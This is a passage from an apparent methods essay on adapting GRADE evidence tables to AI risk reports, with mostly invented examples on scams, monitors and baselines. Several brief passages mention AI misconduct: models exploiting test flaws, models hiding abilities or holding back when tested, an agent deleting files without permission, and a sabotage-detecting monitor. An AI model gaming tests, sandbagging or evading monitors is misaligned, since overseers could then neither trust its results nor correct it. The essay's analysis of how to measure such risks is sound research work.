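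*Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) adapted the system for such questions. Each row gives the rate of an event, with a confidence interval, instead of an effect. The biggest change is that studies following a group of people over time start at high certainty, because there are no two groups for randomisation to make comparable. Trials can be worse evidence here, since they often exclude people who are old or have other illnesses. For example, among patients taking a common type of blood thinner, small and medium-sized trials found about 1.8 bleeding complications per 100 patients a year, while large observational studies found about 2.7.

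The nearest equivalent for AI would be a developer's record of everything that happened in a known number of uses. Suppose a developer checks 2 million sessions with an AI agent and finds six in which the agent deleted files without permission. The rate is 3 per million sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 6.5. The row would contain that rate and interval, the number of sessions, the period, the model version and the certainty rating, but no relative effect.

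Iorio and colleagues judge imprecision by whether the two ends of the interval would lead to different decisions. In their example, a cancer programme offers intensive follow-up to anyone whose risk is above 10 in 1,000 a year. For men with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer, the estimate is 10.2 and the interval runs from 6.3 to 16.4, so the rating goes down. For patients in whom the condition affects only a short stretch of the oesophagus, the interval runs from 3.0 to 5.2, which is entirely below 10, so the rating doesn't change. By the same test, the file-deletion rate would be too imprecise for a company that had promised to withdraw its agent at 5 incidents per million, but precise enough for one whose limit was 10.

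Most collections of AI incidents are weaker than this, because nobody knows how many uses of AI the incidents are drawn from. They also miss cases. Iorio and colleagues describe how a study underestimates a risk when it loses contact with patients, and how older blood tests failed to detect some hepatitis C infections in people on dialysis. A count of AI-assisted scams can miss cases in both ways, since victims may not report the fraud and may never learn that AI played a part. The count shows that such scams happen and gives a minimum number, but nobody can work out a rate from it. Similarly, METR has reported models that exploited flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban treat these reports as examples from particular set-ups, not as estimates of how often leading models cheat.

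The advice from Iorio and colleagues is also harder to apply to surveys taken at a single point in time, because they wrote mainly about studies that follow people over time. *Hypertension in older adults in Africa*, a review of how common high blood pressure is, adapted their advice and gave its surveys a starting rating of moderate certainty.

A survey of this type could also estimate how many users of AI companion apps are lonely. Bengio and colleagues report that the apps have tens of millions of users and that a small share show patterns of increased loneliness. But a single survey can't establish whether the apps made people lonely or lonely people downloaded the apps. For the same reason, *Predictors of Health-Related Quality of Life After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, a review of heart surgery patients, lowered its ratings when all the evidence on a factor came from one-off surveys.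 The claim that companion apps cause loneliness needs a comparison group of people who don't use the apps, so it belongs in a standard row.

### How well a test detects a dangerous property

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. GRADE has a separate format, from medical diagnosis, for claims about how well a test works. *GRADE guidelines: 21 part 2* (Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) explains how to rate such evidence and present it in both kinds of table.

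The two main figures are sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that the test flags, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that it passes. To calculate them, researchers need a reference standard, which is a more trustworthy way of finding out which cases really were dangerous. The table then converts the two percentages into numbers of correct and incorrect results per 1,000 cases. Here is how that would look for an imaginary monitor that reads the records of AI agents' work and flags sabotage, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

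| Result | If 100 in 1,000 records contain sabotage | If 10 in 1,000 records contain sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Sabotage, missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless, passed | 810 | 891 |
| Harmless, flagged | 90 | 99 |

When sabotage is fairly common, half of the flags are correct. When it is rarer, only 9 of 108 flags are correct, so staff who check them will spend most of their time on false alarms. A developer could truthfully advertise the monitor as "90% accurate" in both cases. A full table would add a certainty rating and the number of studies and records behind each row.

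The format suits monitors and filters, because people can check thousands of their decisions by hand. It suits tests of whole models much less well, because there are few models to test and, if one were hiding a dangerous ability, there would be no better method to check the test's result against. Researchers can train models to conceal an ability and see whether the test detects it, but a rater would have to judge how closely those models resemble one that came to conceal an ability without such training.

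Accuracy is also only a step towards what policymakers want to know. In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann and colleagues treat the use of a test as an intervention, because testing has consequences. To support the claim that testing models before release prevents harm, researchers would need to compare outcomes with and without testing, and the result would go in a standard row. Even for accuracy, Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues say that some grounds for rating down the evidence, including imprecision, still need research.

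### What a model can do

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities and write malicious code. One sound demonstration is enough to establish a claim like this. If an AI system finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program and its maintainers confirm the flaw, then AI systems can find such flaws. More cases would show how often they succeed and with what kinds of software. The claim itself involves no average, so there is no effect size or confidence interval to estimate.

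A rater who treated the demonstration as an ordinary study would probably rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, because it is a single uncontrolled case. That rating would be absurd, because anyone can check the demonstration. GRADE makes an exception for harms such as bowel perforation after colonoscopy for similar reasons.

It is hard to be sure that a demonstration is sound, because the answer may have been in the model's training data or a person may have supplied the crucial step. Testers therefore need to record the exact model, its tools and any human help, and have somebody else confirm the result. Repeating the demonstration adds nothing if every repeat has the same flaw. A simple list would present this information better than a GRADE table. For each ability, it could give the system, the date, what the system did, what help it had, who checked the result and how many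 attempts it took.

Claims that a model can't do something are much harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in 2025, conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. A failed test can't prove this. If a model fails at a task 50 times out of 50, the results are still compatible with a success rate of almost 6% per attempt, and at 5% somebody who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Tests can also miss an ability because the prompting was poor or because the model detected the test and held back. A claim of this kind needs a date, because a newer model can make it false within months, and an account of how hard the testers tried.

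Showing that an AI system can do something is also not enough to show that it increases risk. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons. A transcript can prove this capability. Whether the instructions make a novice more likely to succeed is a question about their effect on people. To answer it, researchers would have to compare novices who use the system with novices who have only books and a search engine.

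### Forecasts

Bengio and colleagues expect general-purpose AI to automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. No study can have measured that yet, so any figure for it has to come from a mathematical model, which turns data and assumptions into a prediction. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) describes how to rate such predictions. The approach came out of a 2017 workshop for modellers from fields such as infectious disease, toxicology and health economics.

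Researchers first describe the ideal model for their question, so that the available data do not dictate its structure. They can then build that model, adapt an existing one or use the results of several. How far they can trust the output depends on the model's credibility and the evidence for its inputs. The inputs as a whole can be rated no higher than the lowest-rated input that materially affects the result. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for European screening guidelines, applied this rule by starting each modelled result at the lowest certainty among its main inputs.

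Many AI forecasts would get low certainty ratings. A forecast of jobs lost by 2030 might combine the share of tasks that AI can perform with the share of employers that will adopt it. Researchers may have good data on the first. But if the second is a guess, and raising it from 20% to 60% triples the number of jobs lost, the forecast is no more certain than the guess. The same applies to the pathways in probabilistic risk assessment, where an error in any one probability carries over in full to the final figure.

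A row for a forecast would give the outcome and its date, the predicted value with a range, the models used, the most important inputs and their ratings, and the certainty of the result. If the modellers compared two policies, the row could also have the usual effect columns.

When raters draw on several models, Brozek and colleagues warn against counting a model twice when two teams have run it with different data. Agreement between models that differ in structure is more convincing. They cite a group of HIV models that varied in complexity and assumptions but all predicted that a treatment programme could reduce new infections. They have not yet worked out how raters should combine their judgments about bias or indirectness across models, so an AI team that did this now would have to explain its own method.

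The guidance covers only mathematical models. The *International AI Safety Report* also contains four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Scenarios can help a government prepare for different futures, but a scenario without a probability contains no estimate to rate.

### What experts think and what people report

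Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. A survey could show how many economists hold each view, and the result would technically fit a row for how common something is.

If a row in the table reported a survey of economists, its certainty rating would apply to what economists believe. A good survey might show with high certainty that 60% of economists expect employment to fall, while leaving it very uncertain whether employment will fall. Readers could easily confuse the two, so it would be better to report the spread of opinion in the text, with the wording of the question, the number of respondents and how the researchers chose them.

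Researchers can use interviews to study how people make decisions and why they hold their views. Bengio and colleagues report that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Much of the evidence for that would have to come from people who work at AI companies. GRADE-CERQual is a related system for rating findings from reviews of interviews and other qualitative research. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) shows how to produce its tables.

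CERQual raters look for flaws in the studies' methods and ask how well the finding fits the data, whether the data are rich and plentiful enough, and how closely the studies' settings match the question. Each row of the summary table contains the finding as a sentence, without an effect estimate, along with the level of confidence from high to very low, the reasons for that level and the studies the finding draws on. In an invented example, the finding is that staff described cutting tests short to meet launch dates, and confidence is low because all the interviews came from two companies. Such a row could help a regulator understand how unsafe releases happen, but not estimate how often they happen.

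### Arguments about mechanism

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. Their argument explains how harm could arise but gives no measured effect. Researchers could test part of it by comparing how many errors supervisors catch when an agent acts alone and when it has to wait for approval. The result would fill a standard row. The rest belongs in the text or in a safety case.

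Some arguments need no study. For example, once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it can't recall the model. Guyatt and colleagues make a similar allowance for medical advice when the alternative, such as keeping basic information about schizophrenia from patients' carers, would be "bizarre or laughable". Nobody would run a trial to test that alternative, so rating the evidence would waste time.

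They also warn that guideline panels can mistake a habit for an obvious truth. Listening for abnormal sounds in the arteries of every patient with high blood pressure needs a rating, even though it may seem like good practice, because it could waste time or lead to pointless investigations. The claim that developers can make AI systems more robust by layering safeguards sounds obvious but deserves the same suspicion. Extra layers add very little if one trick gets past all of them, and researchers can measure how much they add.

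### Sorting the findings of the International Report

The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report* covers eight risks, from AI-generated scams to the loss of human autonomy, in 23 sentences. Bengio and colleagues do not sort these sentences by kind, so the classification and counts below are original. Each sentence counts as one finding, classified by its main clause, except for one that only defines loss of control. This gives 22 findings.

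| Kind of finding | Number | Example | Suitable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on people | 4 | AI-written content can be as persuasive as human-written content | Standard row |
| Effect of a safeguard | 1 | Current techniques can reduce failure rates | Standard row |
| How often something occurs | 6 | Criminal groups use AI in their operations | Event-rate row |
| Accuracy of a test | 0 | None | Test-accuracy table |
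| What a model can do | 4 | AI systems can write malicious code | List of demonstrations |
| Forecast | 1 | AI will probably automate many cognitive tasks | Row for modelled evidence |
| Spread of expert opinion | 1 | Economists disagree about jobs | Text |
| Argument about mechanism | 1 | Autonomy makes agents' failures harder to stop | Text |
| Missing evidence | 3 | Data on how common AI scams are remain limited | Text or an empty row |
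| Developers' decisions | 1 | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 | Text |

A finding is a candidate for a standard row if it involves two conditions and reports a result. Four of the 22 findings qualify: those on persuasion, employment, critical thinking and techniques for reducing failures. The fifth finding about effects, that AI use may affect people's ability to make informed choices, reports no result. The summary gives no effect sizes for the four candidates, so a rater would have to find them in the underlying studies.

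Seven more findings could go into an adapted table if the data exist. Six are about how often something occurs, but Bengio and colleagues use phrases such as "sometimes" and "not yet widespread" instead of giving rates. The seventh is the forecast about automation. That leaves 11 findings for a list or the text.

Some of these decisions are debatable. A stricter reader could reject the finding on failure rates because "failures" covers everything from invented facts to faulty code, which would leave three candidates. Counting the finding that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, as a comparison of older and newer models, would instead bring the total to five. The count also leaves out the summary's part on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues make their claim about the evaluation gap and most of their claims about safeguards. Including it would add candidates for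 standard rows.

### Whether tables favour what is easy to measure

None of the four candidates concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A report limited to claims that fit a standard row would cover effects on critical thinking but leave out mass-casualty attacks. Readers might mistake the table for a list of the most important risks, and funders might favor work on outcomes that are easy to score.

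Measurements that are easy to make can still be poor. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. They also cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 to be highly saturated.

Defenders of the tables can answer that an empty row shows where evidence is missing. Cochrane reviewers choose the critical outcomes in advance and include them in the table whether or not there is any data. An AI panel that did the same and listed deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks as critical would have to include that row with no studies in it. A policymaker would be more likely to notice the empty row than to notice that a prose report had left out the topic.

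An empty row is useful where researchers could study the outcome but haven't yet. In medicine, researchers can often use it to choose the next trial. But nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is a deadly attack, so that row would stay empty until it was too late to be useful. A panel could add rows for earlier steps and label them as surrogate outcomes. One row could compare how often novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with and without AI.

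Two outcomes that nobody has studied both get an empty row, even if there is a strong argument that one could happen and hardly any argument that the other could. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose bad measures and those who wait may leave society exposed. A table alone would tend to favour waiting, because it would show the lack of studies but not the argument for acting. For severe risks that nobody can study directly, the argument should therefore appear next to the empty row.

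## Choosing the rows and filling in the effect columns

A panel writing an AI risk report should choose its outcomes first, look for studies second and calculate effects last. In an invented case that shows most of these steps, a regulator is deciding whether chatbots may write messages in a bank's name, which would be useful to both banks and scammers. The report compares chatbots that write such messages with chatbots that refuse.

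### Picking outcomes before seeing results

Cochrane allows at most seven outcomes in a summary-of-findings table. The choice of outcomes depends on what matters to the decision, and in the Cochrane handbook Schünemann and colleagues tell authors to make it in the protocol, the plan they write before the review begins.

*Choosing and Ranking Outcomes*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for groups that prepare its vaccine advice, describes a practical method. Members list every outcome they can think of, good and bad, and each member scores each outcome from 1 to 9. Scores of 7 to 9 mean the outcome is critical to the decision, 4 to 6 that it is important, and 1 to 3 that it matters little. The group compares the average scores and their ranges, because a wide range can mean members disagree or have understood the outcome differently. It then puts the top five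 to seven outcomes in the table. For an Ebola vaccine, one group kept six of eight outcomes, including deaths from Ebola and joint pain from the vaccine, and dropped mouth and skin lesions.

At least one outcome in a GRADE summary-of-findings table must be an undesirable effect, so a table about a vaccine can't list only benefits. AI risk reports are more likely to leave out benefits, so their panels could require a row for a benefit people would lose if the system were restricted.

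Here is how the scores might look for the bank messages, again with invented figures:

| Outcome | Average score (range) | Evidence the panel then finds | Row in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stolen from recipients | 8.6 (8 to 9) | Experiments in which people give away mock bank details | Money stolen, as inferred from bank details given away |
| Severe distress among victims | 7.2 (3 to 9) | None | Severe distress among victims (no studies) |
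| Distrust of genuine bank messages | 6.0 (5 to 7) | Two surveys | Distrust of genuine bank messages |
| Time saved by bank staff | 5.1 (4 to 6) | One trial | Time saved by bank staff |
| Spelling mistakes in scam messages | 1.9 (1 to 3) | Thirty studies | No row |

The outcome with the most studies gets no row. A panel that started from the literature would probably have put it at the top.

Choosing the outcomes in advance also guards against selective outcome reporting, in which authors publish some results and leave out others because of what they show. Cochrane's *Selecting outcomes to be addressed for studies included in the review*, part of its standards for reviewers, describes fixing the timing of measurements in advance as a guard against this, and the same reasoning applies to the outcomes themselves. If a system has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, there is still a 64%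 chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. A critic could print only that one, and a developer with a harmful product could print only the seven outcomes that looked fine, without either table containing an incorrect number.

Guyatt and colleagues want panels to rate the importance of each outcome before they gather the evidence and again once they have summarised it, so the ratings may change. The *GRADE Handbook*, edited by Schünemann and colleagues, gives the example of screening for a dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. A panel might at first rate deaths from any cause as critical. If the evidence then showed that screening clearly prevented deaths from the swelling, but its effect on overall deaths remained uncertain, the panel could reasonably stop treating overall deaths as critical. A biased panel would make the same change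 to get rid of a disappointing result, so an AI panel should publish both sets of scores and explain any change.

### Rows without studies

When a search finds nothing on an important outcome, CDC keeps the row and puts a dash in every cell, including certainty. If the group still feels able to make a recommendation, the gap does not affect the overall certainty rating. Ignoring the gap in this way would be risky for AI, where the outcome without evidence may be the worst one on the list. A panel that followed this rule should at least state next to the recommendation which critical outcomes have no evidence.

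Sometimes a row looks empty only because the panel searched too narrowly. Guyatt and colleagues warn that guideline developers may report no evidence on a treatment for children when they could have used studies of adults. In the invented case, nobody has studied distress caused by chatbot-written scams, but there may be studies of people who lost money to ordinary fraud. The panel could use those studies and lower the certainty rating because the evidence is indirect.

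A row with no studies is different from a row whose studies recorded no cases. In an example from Cochrane's handbook, nine trials tested compression stockings on long flights, and none of the 2,821 people in them had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The table lists the effect as "not estimable" because zero divided by zero has no value. The trials still provide information, since zero cases in 2,821 people would be unlikely if the true risk were much above 1 in 1,000. Schünemann and colleagues add that the certainty might even be high if researchers checked properly for the outcome.

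"No incidents" in an AI report can mean that a developer monitored 3 million sessions and found none, or that nobody looked. The table should show a zero with the number of sessions monitored in the first case, and a dash in the second.

### Labelling surrogates

Panels name a surrogate row as in the ear-infection table, with the outcome people care about first and the measure second. They also score the importance of that outcome, not of the surrogate. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of two procedures for widening a narrowed heart valve. Patients want to know whether their symptoms will return over the years, but the six trials, with 458 patients, measured only the size of the valve opening after 30 months, so the row is called "Heart failure symptoms as inferred from mitral valve area". If there are several surrogates, CDC tells groups to start with the one closest to the real outcome.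 If that outcome is money stolen in a scam, giving away bank details is a closer surrogate than clicking on a link.

Even with the right label, the numbers in the row still describe the surrogate. This matters most with benchmarks. Suppose a new model correctly answers 60% of a set of virology questions and its predecessor answered 30%. The ratio of 2 can't be multiplied by an estimate of how often biological attacks occur to show that the model doubles the risk, because nobody has observed any attacks under either condition. Attackers also need materials, practical skill and the intention to cause harm, so doubling the number of correct answers need not double the risk. The ratio even depends on how hard the questions are. On an easier set, the same two models might score 95% and 90%, a ratio of only 1.06.

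An accurate row would have a title such as "Deaths from biological attacks, as inferred from answers to virology questions". It would give the two scores and leave the effect on deaths blank.

### From a risk ratio to an absolute effect

For outcomes that either happen or don't, two formulas fill in the effect columns:

- Risk with the intervention = baseline risk × risk ratio
- Absolute effect = risk with the intervention − baseline risk

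*Uncertainties in baseline risk estimates and confidence in treatment effects* (Spencer, Iorio and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The risk ratio is 0.34. Among patients whose risk is 22 strokes per 1,000 a year, treatment lowers it to about 7, which is 15 fewer. Among those who start at 45 per 1,000, treatment lowers the risk to 15, which is 30 fewer, so the same ratio produces twice the benefit.

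AI risks can differ far more than that. In the invented case, suppose people are 1.5 times as likely to give away their bank details when scammers can use a chatbot that writes in a bank's name. The baseline risk is 1 in 10 among people who have already replied to a scammer and 1 in 100,000 among everyone who receives a bulk message.

| Group (invented figures) | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot writes the message (95% CI) | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Difference (95% CI) |
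|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have replied to a scammer | 100 per 1,000 | 150 per 1,000 (120 to 190) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | 50 more per 1,000 (20 to 90 more) |
| Everyone who receives a bulk message | 10 per million | 15 per million (12 to 19) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | 5 more per million (2 to 9 more) |

The difference for one person is 10,000 times as large in the first row. Cochrane recommends giving risks per 100 or per 1,000 people, but the second row would contain only zeros if its risks were rounded to whole numbers per 1,000. The second row may still describe the larger problem. If scammers send messages to a billion people, 5 more victims per million adds up to 5,000 more victims, while 50 more per 1,000 among 2,000 people who have replied adds up to 100. A report for a government should therefore also give the number of people exposed, perhaps in the comments column.

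Both rows rely on the risk ratio being the same in the two groups. Schünemann and colleagues cite studies showing that relative effects in medicine vary less between populations than absolute effects do, but those studies don't establish the same for chatbots. People who have already replied to a scammer may be so trusting that better writing makes little difference, so researchers would need to test both groups.

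A risk ratio above 1 also can't hold at every baseline. At a baseline of 80%, a ratio of 1.5 would give a risk of 120%. Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which compares the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The formula is then:

- Risk with the intervention = (odds ratio × baseline risk) ÷ (1 − baseline risk + odds ratio × baseline risk)

At a baseline risk of 80%, an odds ratio of 1.5 gives a risk of about 86%. Treating an odds ratio as a risk ratio gives almost the same answer when the outcome is rare, but can be badly misleading when it is common.

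Authors also have to define the event the same way throughout. For the safeguard that cut the success rate of attacks from 2% to 1%, the risk ratio is 0.5 if the event is a successful attack and about 1.01 if it is a failed attack.

In their 2013 paper on outcomes of this kind, Guyatt and colleagues let authors handle an interval that includes no difference by writing that the results fail to show a difference, printing only the interval, or adding a comment about the uncertainty. For AI harms, printing the interval is the safest choice. Suppose the risk ratio is 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8, and the baseline is 10 cases per 1,000. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 3 fewer to 18 more cases per 1,000, but a reader who saw only "no difference shown" might conclude that the system was safe.

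### Where baseline risks come from

The best source of typical risks is a large observational study of people like those the decision affects, preferably one that separates high-risk from low-risk groups by an easily measured trait. If there isn't one, authors can use the comparison groups in the trials. Cochrane allows up to three typical risks for each outcome and asks for the source of each in a footnote. Authors who don't know the typical risks can use the second-lowest and second-highest risks from the included studies.

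Sources of baseline risk can disagree even for common illnesses. The warfarin guideline panel took its baselines from six trials from the early 1990s, which had enrolled fewer than 10% of the patients they screened. A newer, broader database suggested that strokes were about half as common. Spencer and colleagues calculate that using the database would have reduced the benefit for patients in the middle risk group from 30 to 16 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients. For patients at lower risk, it might have reversed the recommendation. The panel kept the older figures because it suspected that the database had missed some strokes.

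The usual confidence intervals for absolute effects reflect uncertainty about the relative effect but treat the baseline risk as exact. A guideline on a severe complication of fertility treatment estimated that a blood thinner would prevent 26 clots per 1,000 women, with an interval from 13 to 42. The baseline risk of 4.1% came from 49 women, and its interval ran from 1.1% to 13.7%. Spencer and colleagues show that if both uncertainties are included, the drug might prevent as few as 4 clots per 1,000 or as many as 110. The two estimates are unlikely to both be at their extremes, so a proper 95% interval would be somewhat narrower, but still much wider than the published one.

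Arithmetic mistakes are also easy to miss. In Cochrane's stockings example, the table gives the high-risk baseline for clots without symptoms as 20 per 1,000, but its footnote gives 30. The table lists the risk with stockings as 2 per 1,000, which fits a baseline of 20, but the upper limit of 8 fits only a baseline of 30.

### When the baseline is missing or disputed

The baseline for a serious AI harm could be the risk in a world without AI or the risk with every existing model except the new one, and experts may not agree on which to use. Medical researchers can make a new drug look better by choosing a poor comparison. Guyatt and colleagues describe trials in which manufacturers compared new antipsychotic drugs with excessive doses of an older one, which exaggerated how much less toxic the new drugs were. Comparing novices who have a new AI model with novices who have none could exaggerate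 the danger from that model, since the second group could have used an older one. But comparing only with the previous model could make each release look harmless while the total risk grew. The header should state which comparison the panel chose.

A second problem with rare harms is that the records contain few cases and miss others, and an unprecedented harm has no cases at all. If conditions have stayed much the same, 50 years without a case are still consistent with an annual risk of up to about 6%, the same limit as for the model that failed all 50 attempts. That limit is too high to be much use for a catastrophe. Experts can get a lower figure by looking at similar events, but their baselines could differ many times over if one expert chose all terrorist attacks and another chose only attacks with biological weapons.

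A panel has three reasonable ways to handle this.

A table can show several baseline rows, which works best when readers can tell which group they belong to and also helps when the decision depends on the baseline. Spencer and colleagues discuss a drug that prevents blood clots after brain surgery. At the average baseline of 2.1%, it would prevent 9 clots per 1,000 patients but cause 11 more cases of bleeding in the brain. In individual studies, however, the share of patients with clots ranged from 0% to 10%. At 10%, the drug would prevent 44 clots per 1,000 patients, and its advantages could outweigh the bleeding.

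If sources disagree about the baseline risk for the same group, the panel can print a range. For example, if the sources put the baseline between 1 and 20 cases per million and the risk ratio is 1.5, the effect is between 0.5 and 10 more cases per million. The panel should explain that this range comes from disagreement between sources and is not a confidence interval.

If the baseline is little more than a guess, the panel can leave out the absolute effect and explain why. The drawback is that readers will see "doubles the risk" without knowing whether the risk was large to begin with. One remedy is to work out how high the baseline would have to be for the effect to matter:

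- Baseline needed = smallest important increase ÷ (risk ratio − 1)

For example, if a government would act on an extra annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and the risk ratio is 1.5, the baseline would have to be at least 1 in 5,000. Experts can then debate whether the baseline is that high. GRADE has no standard column for this threshold, so it belongs in the comments. The calculation also requires a measured risk ratio for the harm itself, which most catastrophic risks don't have.

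### Outcomes measured on a scale

Many effects of AI are a matter of degree. When every study uses a familiar measure, such as minutes saved, the table can give just the average difference. If the scale is unfamiliar, readers also need to know its range, which end is worse, and the smallest difference that matters. For an AI harm, the panel should base that smallest difference on the views of the people who might suffer the harm, and set it before seeing the results.

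When studies use different scales, authors need a common unit. Johnston, Patrick and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses*, compare five options, using 34 trials of the antidepressant paroxetine with 5,736 patients:

| Presentation | Paroxetine compared with placebo | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people) | 0.31 lower | Hard to interpret, and depends on how varied the patients were |
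| Points on the best-known scale | 2.47 lower out of 50 | Readers need to know that the smallest important difference is 7 |
| Share of patients with an important improvement | 11 more per 100 | Relies on questionable statistical assumptions |
| Ratio of the two averages | 1.27 | Readers need to know the average on placebo |
| Smallest important differences | 0.38 lower | Someone must have established what that difference is |

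The choice of presentation can change a reader's impression of an effect. An average drop of 2.47 points looks trivial when the smallest difference that matters is 7 points, but an important improvement for 11 more patients in every 100 does not. Both can describe the same result because an average doesn't show how the benefit is spread across patients. Johnston and colleagues recommend that authors always consider the share of patients with an important improvement, together with at least one other presentation.

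The ratio also needs a clear direction. Johnston and colleagues describe 1.27 as a 27% reduction in depression scores, but dividing a lower score by a higher one would give a number below 1. The figure would make sense if the averages measured improvement.

The spread of effects across users matters at least as much for AI harms. If an AI companion app raised loneliness by an average of 1 point on a 60-point scale, every user might be 1 point lonelier, or 5% of users might be 20 points lonelier while the rest were unaffected. A regulator would worry much more about the second case. The table should give the share of users whose loneliness rose by an important amount. Authors should choose the cut-off for an important amount in advance and check whether other cut-offs lead to a different conclusion. Otherwise they could easily pick the one that gives the most striking result.

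Standard deviations are a poor unit to use alone because their size depends on who took part. A 5-point difference is half a standard deviation among similar students whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but a fifth of one in a more varied sample with a standard deviation of 25.

### Results that cannot be pooled

When a row describes unpooled results in words, McKenzie and Brennan (2019), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, consider it unacceptable to base the description on how many studies found a statistically significant effect. Suppose a chatbot causes a harm and each of ten small studies has a 40% chance of detecting it. About four will find a significant effect, and an author who counts them could report that most studies found no harm. McKenzie and Brennan also want a table or graph of the individual results, so that readers can see the pattern.

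### Separate rows for models and users

The two groups of scam targets have separate rows because their baseline risks differ so much. Splitting a row because the relative effect differs requires good evidence, which is more convincing when researchers predicted the difference, including its direction, and tested both groups in the same study. In medicine, relative effects rarely depend on who the patients are, so authors usually start with a single row.

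There is more reason to expect a difference with AI models because the product has changed. If an older model multiplies a risk by 1.1 and a newer one by 1.6, an average of about 1.3 would describe neither. The row should name the models and give the test dates.

Often the only available studies will be of the older model. Medical panels face the same problem with glucose monitors for people with diabetes, which have improved rapidly since the late 1990s. Guyatt and colleagues report that guideline developers either exclude studies of obsolete devices or include them and lower the certainty. Lowering the certainty is usually better for AI, because excluding every study of an old model could leave the table almost empty. But it is not enough if there is a specific reason to think the old result no longer holds. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths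 from covid-19. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies had become much less effective against it. A guideline panel strongly recommended against them without waiting for new trials. A panel assessing an AI safeguard should respond the same way if attackers find a method that gets past it.

Some users will also switch a safeguard off or never turn it on. In a trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to bowel cancer screening reduced the risk of the disease by 18%, although many of those invited never went. An analysis that focused on Norway estimated a 45% reduction for people who did go, but this estimate had a higher risk of bias. The first figure is more useful to a government planning a programme, and the second to somebody deciding whether to attend. A report on parental controls for chatbots might likewise need one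 row for families who are offered the controls and another for families who use them.

Splitting every row by model and user group would soon make the table unreadable. Six outcomes, three models and two user groups would produce 36 rows. A panel can avoid this by splitting a row only where the difference could change the decision. Cochrane also lets authors put very different populations in separate tables.

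## Recording the certainty rating and the reasons for it

Once the effect columns are full, the panel has to decide how far to trust each row. It starts with the evidence profile.

### An example profile

In the invented case about chatbots and bank messages, 150 in every 1,000 people who had already replied to a scammer gave away their bank details when the chatbot wrote the message, compared with 100 when it refused. Suppose those figures come from four randomised experiments with 2,140 people, 267 of whom gave away details. Here is the profile for that row, turned on its side to make room for the notes:

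| Ground | Judgment | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Not serious | |
| Inconsistency | Not serious | |
| Indirectness | Serious, down one level | All four experiments used mock bank details. People may guard their own more carefully. |
| Imprecision | Not serious | Only 267 people gave away details, but even the lower limit, 20 more per 1,000, is above the smallest increase the panel considers important (10 per 1,000). |
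| Publication bias | Undetected | |

The panel downgrades the row by one level, to moderate. Three cells have no note because nobody is likely to dispute those judgments. The imprecision cell has a note, even though the panel didn't downgrade for imprecision, because a critic could object that 267 events is too few under GRADE's rule of thumb of more than 400.

The rating also depends on the outcome. If the row were about money stolen, the panel would probably take off a second level for indirectness, because not everyone who gives away bank details loses money.

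### What a useful note contains

Santesso, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 3*, went through 60 published notes from Cochrane reviews and World Health Organization guidelines to work out what makes a note useful. They concluded that it should be concise (about two printed lines at most), informative, relevant to its audience, easy to understand and accurate. Some of their examples, in shortened form:

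| Poor note | Better note | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patients knew which treatment they were getting; not downgraded. | Patients knew their treatment, but the people who assessed the outcome did not. | No reason for the decision |
| The confidence interval includes no difference. | The interval fits both an important benefit and an important harm. | Readers can't tell why this matters |
| Downgraded because there was only one trial. | Downgraded because there were few events and the interval is wide. | One trial can be large enough to be precise |
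| No serious inconsistency; all the trials agree. | (No note) | Repeats the judgment |

Raters often mistakenly note that they couldn't assess inconsistency because they found only one study. Under GRADE, they should record no inconsistency, since there are no other studies whose results could differ.

Santesso and colleagues also list what to record for each ground:

- Risk of bias: which flaw the raters found, in how many of the studies, and how much those studies contribute to the result.
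- Inconsistency: how far the estimates differ, whether their intervals overlap, and any explanation the raters looked for.
- Indirectness: which part of the question the studies fail to match.
- Imprecision: what each end of the interval would mean for the decision, and whether there were enough people or events.
- Publication bias: the reason for suspicion, such as a set of small positive studies with commercial sponsors.

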